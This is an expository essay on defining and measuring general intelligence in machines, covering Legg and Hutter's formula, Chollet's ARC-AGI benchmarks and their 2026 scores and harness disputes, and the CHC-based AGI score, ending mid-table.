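Legg and Veness built a working approximation of Υ, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, one symbol after another. Each extra bit halves the chance that a given program comes up, so simple environments turn up more often and the rewards need no further weighting. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. This takes far less computation than an earlier test by other researchers, which had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

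Their reference machine was BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, and they added a ninth for random events. Each program read the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran every program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

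Legg and Veness tested six artificial agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. After 100,000 turns per program, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that only tracked each action's average reward, three versions of a standard learning method, and a practical approximation of AIXI. The AIXI approximation learned slowly, though, and lost its lead in shorter trials. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the order of the output.

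This is encouraging, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that they only made small changes to one machine. They also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents in the order they expected. That standard works for six simple algorithms, but not where experts disagree about the order, as they do for people and language models. Almost 40 per cent of the environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found the shortest dull. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. This suggests a person taking the test would find much of it trivial or baffling.

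Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the same test to people and a machine. The machine used Q-learning, which in its basic form keeps a table of estimated long-term rewards for each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every move. Legg and Veness describe the test environments as small worlds of three, six or nine states with random connections. A subject moved from state to state while the reward and the punishment moved along a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated each world's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a common file-compression program.

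The people did no better than Q-learning. Hardly anyone will accept that a person is no more intelligent than such a short program, so something must be wrong with the test as a measure of general intelligence. Legg and Veness suspect that worlds built from simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also think the test differs greatly from universal intelligence, because its environments come from a small fixed family rather than the full range of programs. So the result counts against this test more than against Legg and Hutter's definition.

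But they suspected that people might not score highly under the definition itself, and the experiment gives that suspicion some support. Knowing about ice and bears probably helped people beat DQN at Frostbite, but such knowledge is useless in a world of nine unlabelled states. Designers often remove familiar content to make a test fair to every kind of subject, but that content may be what human intelligence works best on. An abstract test can therefore make the gap between people and machines disappear even if no machine has become more capable.

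### Whether any intelligence is general

A more radical objection is that general intelligence can't exist. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if you average over all possible problems and give each the same weight, all methods do equally well. Suppose an agent has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next one. Half of all possible continuations begin with 0 and half with 1, so any prediction rule is right half the time, and guessing 0 is sensible only if patterns tend to continue.

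Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply, because the theorems assume that all environments have equal weight, while Υ gives simpler ones more. This is correct, but it means that the ranking of agents depends on the weights, so an agent can only be generally intelligent relative to some view of which environments matter. Under equal weights all agents get the same score, and under Leike and Hutter's contrived weights almost any agent can get the highest score.

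The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a similar objection about people. In a December 2025 interview, he said there is no such thing as general intelligence and argued that human intelligence is highly specialised. People handle the physical world and one another well because evolution prepared them for both, but they are poor at chess. He thought they seem general to themselves only because they can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve.

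Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that a finite system has to specialise to some degree because of the no-free-lunch theorems, but he thought the brain was still extremely general. He argued that a system with the brain's kind of architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He cited chess as evidence, since people invented the game and some of them play it brilliantly with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

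LeCun answered by calculating that brains can implement only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for classifying signals from the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules that answer yes or no to each signal. About 3 × 10^15 bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can implement at most about 2^(3 × 10^15) of these rules.

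The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of yeses and noes, with no description shorter than the list itself. No one needs to compute them, and their weight in Legg and Hutter's formula is practically zero. A brain that cannot compute any of them could still be general in every way that anyone cares about.

Hassabis's appeal to what a brain could learn in principle has the opposite weakness. By that standard, a cheap laptop with unlimited memory is general too. The standard also ignores speed. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every step of a chess engine's program by hand, but a single move might take longer than a lifetime. Measurement should depend on how well a system does with the time and experience it actually gets. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and he seems to be right. Both men accept that brains cover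 a wide range of problems and that no finite system covers them all equally well, but they disagree about whether a range as wide as ours should be called "general".

The practical response is to state which tasks count. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a chosen distribution of tasks. This definition has the same form as Υ, but its weights depend on which tasks people want done rather than on program length. It doesn't assume that intelligence is a single hidden property or that a fixed list of tasks will always represent it. Dhar and colleagues would rather drop the word "intelligence", partly because they found that users did not necessarily prefer models with high scores on intelligence benchmarks.

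An average can't distinguish a model that fails only the hardest tasks from one that fails only trivial ones, so they also arrange tasks by difficulty, plot how success changes with difficulty, and measure generality as one divided by the spread of the successes. This catches erratic models, but it can also give a more capable model a lower score. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a generality of 0.31, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has only 0.11. The number may be useful for judging how predictable a model is, but it can't by itself measure the distance to human intelligence.

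### Intelligence as prediction

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that would mean the same thing for people and machines. Chen takes the method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that an exact scientific replacement for a vague everyday word can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. For example, when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they departed from ordinary usage but got a more useful concept of fish. Following Carnap, Chen judges a definition by whether it stays reasonably close to ordinary usage, uses exact terms, leads to new laws and measurements, and is simple.

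Chen applies these standards to six definitions of intelligence:

- what IQ tests measure
- the ability to solve complex problems
- the ability to maximise rewards, the approach that Hutter's work represents
- adaptation to an environment
- efficiency in learning, which the AI researcher François Chollet favours
- the ability to predict

Chen is wary of words such as "broad" and "complex" in a definition, because people can interpret them as they like. Legg and Hutter's verbal definition has this fault because it uses the phrase "wide range of environments". Their formula is exact, but it leaves the choice of reference machine open.

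Prediction comes out best of the six. Chen finds that it explains a lot and that researchers can test it. It also lets us compare people and machines directly. A program that predicts the next letter of a text well can store the text in less space, because it needs few bits for letters it predicted with high probability. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people's predictions corresponded to about 1 bit. This measured the gap on a scale with a true zero. The figures are long out of date, since large language models train on almost exactly this task.

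Legg and Hutter also saw the weakness of such a test. A young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world, but hardly any of it would help to predict an encyclopedia. Someone still has to choose what the subjects predict. If the task were to predict where a dropped cup will roll, the child might do better than a program that stores the whole encyclopedia.

Chen objects that prediction alone doesn't explain behaviour. Someone who correctly foresees rain every morning and never takes an umbrella is a good forecaster but doesn't seem very intelligent. Chen therefore proposes the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", in which intelligence is the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions. As part of the hypothesis, Chen also distinguishes predictions that a system makes spontaneously from those it makes in reaction to something, and uses this distinction to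 explain creativity and planning.

The addition makes the definition more plausible but harder to apply to machines. We can usually tell what a person gains by staying dry. A weather model predicts rain better than any farmer, but only the people who use its predictions benefit from them. A tester could give the model a goal and reward it for reaching that goal, but would then have to decide which goals to include and how much each should count. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid these choices by including every environment.

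## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, made the opposite decision and kept only the tasks that matter to people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that no mind is general in an absolute sense, just as no body is. A very fit person can climb Everest, swim across a lake and play basketball, which goes far beyond what evolution on the African savannah prepared people to do, but could not survive on Venus. Minds have similar limits. People navigate easily in two dimensions, less easily in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet concludes that anyone who calls a machine generally intelligent has to specify a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one researchers can sensibly assess for now.

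Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure within that range. Their formula scores an agent on how well it does, regardless of how much help it had, while he wants to measure how little help a system needs to learn something new.

### Two ways to buy skill

In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a program would need most human mental abilities to play chess well, because people use planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play. Deep Blue won without most of these, and its makers learned little about human thinking. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill like this by building knowledge into a program or by giving it more training data.

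A program can perform a task well without being intelligent, either because its developers built in the knowledge it needs or because it has enough data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the answer into a program, the correct answer shows the engineer's intelligence rather than the program's, and the program will fail on the next puzzle. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge list of video game situations, with a good move for each, and always looks up the nearest match. With enough entries, it could beat anyone at that game without getting better at any other.

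Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. In 2019 Chollet thought neural networks in general worked much like the look-up program. That description doesn't fit today's language models well, because they can start on a new task after reading one sentence. His point about measurement still holds, because a high score can reflect what the developers put in as well as what the system worked out.

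### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the skill a system gains, weighted by how hard it is to generalise from practice to the test, and divided by the knowledge and experience the system used. In symbols:

I = Avg [ ω θ Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- Avg is the average over all tasks in the chosen range.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω (omega) is the value people place on reaching it.
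- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of practice situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. Take the system as it was before practice, plus the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. GD is the share of a full solution that someone would still have to write.
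- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contained before it started practising.
- E is experience, the relevant information that practice offered and the system hadn't yet absorbed. If a slow learner needs the same information again, it counts again, so E can exceed 1.

Suppose two learners take up an unfamiliar card game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. Both already know 200 of those bits, such as the fact that players take turns. The fast learner learns the other 800 bits in 10 games. The slow learner has to see everything six times, so it needs 60 games. GD is 0.5 for both, and we can set θ and ω to 1. A third player is a program with the whole game built in.

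| Player | Practice games | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 60 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Built-in program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three end up equally good at the game. By Chollet's measure, the fast learner is five times as intelligent as the slow one on this task. The ratio is five rather than six because the measure also counts the knowledge they share. The built-in program scores zero because it had nothing left to learn.

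Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Its result therefore also depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet acknowledges that the values ω are subjective. It is also hard to determine how much a person knows before starting. Chollet's practical advice is to compare only systems with similar prior knowledge, on tasks that both can learn, and see which needs less practice to reach the same level.

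The definition leaves out the use of existing knowledge, which many people would call intelligence. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at once because of her 30 years' experience gets no credit for what she already knew. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker similarly doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. Chollet would not object much, because he offers the definition as a useful one for research and says that others may be valid.

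### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is Chollet's attempt to put the definition into practice. The only prior knowledge it requires is what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations that infants seem to have from birth or soon after. Infants expect objects to hold together and persist, and some objects to pursue goals. They also have a sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words, and solving them doesn't require learned concepts such as what a cat or an arrow is.

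A puzzle starts with about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair shows a symmetrical pattern with a piece missing, and the second shows the complete pattern. In another, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker works out the rule, gets a new first grid and has to draw the second from scratch, with the right size and the right colour in every cell. Chollet allowed three attempts, and the score is the percentage of puzzles solved. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

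This score is far simpler than Chollet's formula and doesn't divide by knowledge or experience. He tried to hold both constant through the design of the puzzles, so that a plain percentage would reflect efficiency. If a developer finds a way to give a system thousands of hours of practice on similar puzzles, the percentage goes up and no longer reflects efficiency.

In 2019 Chollet said only that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles without training. There is better evidence about human performance on ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, whose puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, reports that more than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make sure that all were solvable. People spend about 30 seconds on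 a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 per cent, partly by adjusting a network further on each new puzzle before it answered. Language models did poorly however large they became, until OpenAI's o1 and o3 began writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent in July 2026.

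Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and 14 months later ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5 per cent for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports some of the scores in between. The winner of the 2025 competition, whose rules limited computing power, got 24 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got 37.6 per cent, and the company Poetiq reached 54 per cent by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly.

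### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

A static puzzle tests how well someone infers a rule from given examples, but not how well they look for the examples they need. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, says the third version of the benchmark would therefore be interactive and compare how efficiently people and machines learn by acting.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game's first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided letters, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000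 attempts.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Participants had 90 minutes, no instructions and one attempt at each game. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ten people tried each game, and that a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. So the often repeated claim that people solve 100 per cent of the games means that somebody has solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

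The score depends on how many moves a system makes, compared with people who completed the same level. ARC Prize ranks those people by their number of moves and takes the one in the middle as the baseline. For each level,

level score = (baseline moves ÷ system's moves)².

ARC Prize divides the baseline number of moves by the number the system takes, then squares the result to penalise systems that try everything until something works. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. A system that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus, but this can't make up for levels it never finishes.

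Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many moves as the baseline on those three levels, it scores 10 per cent. The final score is the average over all games.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a system solved few games. A system could complete every level of every game and still score 7.8 per cent if it took about three and a half times as many moves as the baseline. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, took that model's score of 7.8 per cent to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, and wrote that people reliably score above 90 per cent. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*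 (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the 25 public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the rules should produce an average well below 100, because many people give up before the last level and others take more moves than they need.

### The scores and the harness dispute

The scores below are for the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize shows to systems but does not publish.

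| Date in 2026 | System | Harness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The rescoring in April, which used a more lenient human baseline, put Opus 4.6 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that Gemini led with 0.37 per cent. Opus then had 0.25 per cent. After the rescoring, Opus had 0.50 per cent and Gemini had 0.40. I would not read much into the order of scores this low. No newer record seems to have replaced Astra's. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) was still reporting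 the same two figures on 28 October.

At the launch, ARC Prize tested every model with the same short prompt and no added tools, so that scores wouldn't depend on people's insight into particular games. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness after studying some of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Like the engineer's IQ program, the harness contained people's insight into certain kinds of game, and that insight didn't transfer.

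In July, OpenAI complained about how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of that too. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

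Chollet accepted most of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in his reply he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists two kinds of result. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

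Critics have attributed Astra's 99.9 per cent score to the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also objects to a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because the two models used different harnesses.

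That objection is right, but the headline goes too far. Under the Standard arrangement, the score rose from 7.8 for Sol to 62.7 for Astra. With reasoning kept and compaction on, Sol scored 38.3 on the public games and Astra scored 99.9 on the semi-private ones, which are harder. So the model made a large difference under either arrangement, and so did the harness.

The Adapter seems to me the fairer of the two for a comparison with people. The testers in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. To match the Standard harness, they would have had to forget their thoughts after each move and start again from their notes, and ARC Prize didn't test anyone that way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Both reasons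 are sound, but neither makes it a like-for-like test against people. Even Astra's Standard score of 62.7 per cent would be above the human average if OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for that average is about right and people do no better on the harder games.

Memory is easier to justify than other additions. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. This is the company's own figure, and it would mean little if it came from the public games, where a program that only replays human moves scores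 100.

### What a solved game costs

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, because Chollet's idea of efficiency extends to money and energy. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game if it played each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or about $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game completed. Leaving out that bonus, Astra cost about 27 times as much per attempt.

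But people often failed. If two in ten people solve a game, one solution takes five attempts on average. Those attempts cost about $64, and the bonus brings the total to $69. If six in ten solve it, a solution costs about $26. Astra therefore cost roughly 5 to 13 times as much as a person per solved game, depending on the game.

ARC Prize also makes a comparison that favours people far more. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity for a whole session would cost 0.6 cents. This compares a brain's energy use alone with a retail price that has to cover chips, buildings and profit, so it is weak evidence about relative efficiency.

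More reasoning didn't always cost more. With the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while its run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791 and scored only 35.2 per cent.

By 2025, a machine's solution to one of the older static puzzles could cost about as much as a person's. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and solved 37.6 per cent of them, so each solution cost about $5.85. A person who takes five minutes per puzzle would cost about $6.40 at the rate ARC Prize later paid its game testers. Poetiq's more accurate method cost $30 per puzzle, several times as much as a person.

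### Whether the gap closed or the tests were learnable

AI scores on each version rose from very low to nearly perfect, in about a year for the second and half a year for the third. But ARC Prize designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*). It drops games that too few people can solve and looks for ones that current models can't. Models' near-zero scores at launch, next to 100 per cent for people, are partly a result of that selection. The scores therefore don't establish that three gaps opened and closed. They are evidence that models trailed people on some tasks, but they don't measure how far machines are from people overall.

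ARC Prize believes that developers' training, deliberately or not, made the first two versions easier than intended. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC assigns to these numbers, but the model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or said which number stood for which colour. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning.

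In Chollet's formula, such practice raises P and lowers GD, so the same score represents less intelligence. The percentages don't show whether a system learned quickly or was already well prepared.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is harder to prepare for. ARC Prize published only 25 games, made them easier than the private ones and left out many of the private games' mechanics. But the format has been public since the 2025 preview, so a company could train a model on similar games. The Decoder reports some evidence that this happened. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are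 consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Astra's results are harder to dismiss. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Counting only moves does favour a system that thinks a lot before it acts, but the same rule applied to the human testers.

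I think both explanations are partly true. Preparation probably accounts for some of the rise, and nobody outside the companies can say how much. But the private games were new to Astra, and knowing a genre doesn't reveal the rules of a particular game. On short games with fixed rules and a definite way to win, the gap between machines and humans in learning from a few tries has mostly closed, at least for a model that can remember its own reasoning.

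ARC Prize's reading is similar. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the model a "meaningful step change" in learning efficiency. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world. It plans further tests, possibly of open-ended invention. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Some skills will remain untested for a long time, so this definition leaves room for more tests, and it means that no single ARC test could ever show that the gap had closed.

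The first requirement on Chollet's list for a good benchmark was evidence that success on it predicts success at real tasks. Dhar and colleagues found only a limited relationship between models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI and their results in answering questions, extracting information from text and programming. Their 2025 comparison doesn't cover ARC-AGI-3, which may predict better because it tests exploring and planning, and most jobs involve both.

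## Scoring machines against a list of human abilities

A system that masters ARC-AGI-3 can explore an unfamiliar game and work out its rules, but it may not be able to follow a film, hold a spoken conversation or remember a name until the next day. No single puzzle covers everything a human mind does, so psychologists give people many short tests and report a score for each kind of ability. Several groups of researchers now want to test machines this way. In the best-known scheme, puzzles like Chollet's count mainly towards induction, which is worth 4 points out of 100.

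### A map of human abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory sorts human mental abilities into three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a face to a name or finding a way through a maze by eye. The middle level consists of a few broad abilities, including reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed. The top level is the general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the theory over the past three decades.

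The levels come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding tests on which the same people do well. Suppose people who remember pairs of words well usually also remember pairs of pictures well, and both scores are less closely related to skill at arithmetic. A psychologist would infer that the two memory tests draw on one narrow ability. Researchers have done this with different sets of tests for more than a century. Some psychologists still dispute the resulting list of human mental abilities, but it is probably the most thorough one available. It describes how scores vary among people, which matters when a machine takes the tests.

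### How the AGI score works

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues turned the map into a test for machines in *A Definition of AGI*. The group included Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. Their test leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out earning power because, they point out, a narrow technology such as the iPhone can bring in billions without being generally intelligent.

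The test covers ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. Each broad ability consists of narrower ones with their own points. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. To get the points for common sense, a system has to exceed 85 per cent on one set of questions about everyday physical situations and 80 per cent on another about everyday morality, without using a search engine. If it misses either threshold, it gets no points for common sense.

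For science, the testers use the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take for university credit. A system gets 1 point if it earns the top grade in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2 points if it does so in two or all three. Other tests are less formal. A tester checks reading by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", and long-term memory by asking what the main conflict was in a film that the system watched last weekend.

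Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated" to mean someone who has mastered everything on the list, and so scores 100 points, rather than someone with a degree. The top Advanced Placement grade often puts a pupil in roughly the best fifth of those who take the exam, so many university graduates would probably miss some points. The score therefore measures how far a machine is from an idealised adult. A machine could score below 100 and still do better than most people who take the same tests.

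The rules cap each ability at 10 points, so a model that solves research problems in mathematics scores no higher on that ability than a model that can reliably do school algebra and calculus. The cap follows from the emphasis on versatility, but it limits the score to measuring how far a machine is behind people, not how far it is ahead.

### Where the 57 per cent comes from

The table gives the scores of GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, with the points that GPT-5 missed.

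| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2), adapting to unstated rules (1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images (3), sounds (2), combining the senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything (10) |
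| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up answers (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2), reasoning (2), generating images and video (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Voice (1), speech sounds (1), rhythm (1), music (1) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic (7) |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points are for visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the tested version couldn't take in images or sound. Another 13 are for mathematics and reasoning. Adding the points together counts a new input channel and better reasoning as the same kind of progress, although taking off a blindfold doesn't make a person more intelligent.

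About half of GPT-5's points, 29 of 57, come from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where a model can draw most directly on its training text. It scores 28 out of 70, or 40 per cent, on the other seven abilities. A psychologist who merged the first three abilities into one would report a wider gap from the same results. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

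In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. Adding a few points to the old scores for newer systems would be guesswork, because improvement in one ability implies little about the others. In Khoja and Hiscott's forecast, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

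GPT-5 may not be the best system of its generation at every ability on the list. On a test of obscure facts, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often. Hendrycks and colleagues might have given Claude some of the 4 points that GPT-5 lost for making things up.

### The zero for memory

Long-term memory storage is the only ability in which both models scored zero. The tests measure recall of things like a name from yesterday's meeting, this week's new format for a balance sheet, or the shopping list. A model with fixed weights can't recall these after the conversation in which it learned them ends. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and think it is perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

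Users can work around a model's weak long-term memory by pasting months of documents into its context or connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one ability to cover for a weakness in another. A long context uses working memory in place of storage, which they say is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They also think search hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no store of its own experiences that it can update. As a remedy, they suggest a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

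DeepMind's researchers disagree on whether it matters how a system remembers. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

The DeepMind position seems better for measurement, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues define their own test by tasks that a system can or can't do. If long contexts and notes fail after a few weeks, a tester can show this by waiting that long before asking, without deciding in advance which methods count as real memory. Experiments by Asawa and colleagues suggest that these methods would partly work. Models that kept a full record or a notepad achieved only about a fifth to a quarter of the available gain from experience. A score of zero is probably too low for the products that people use, though it is right for a model alone.

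### How the combining rule changes the result

Fourati argues that adding up the points hides serious failures and proposes a stricter calculation. It uses a family of averages,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p),

where the s values are the ten scores out of 100 and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the three give 50, 30 and 18. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score.

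Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. It equals the ordinary average when a system's ten scores are all equal, and is lower when they are uneven. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

I have added a column showing what would happen if GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for memory storage and nothing else had changed.

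| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one memory point |
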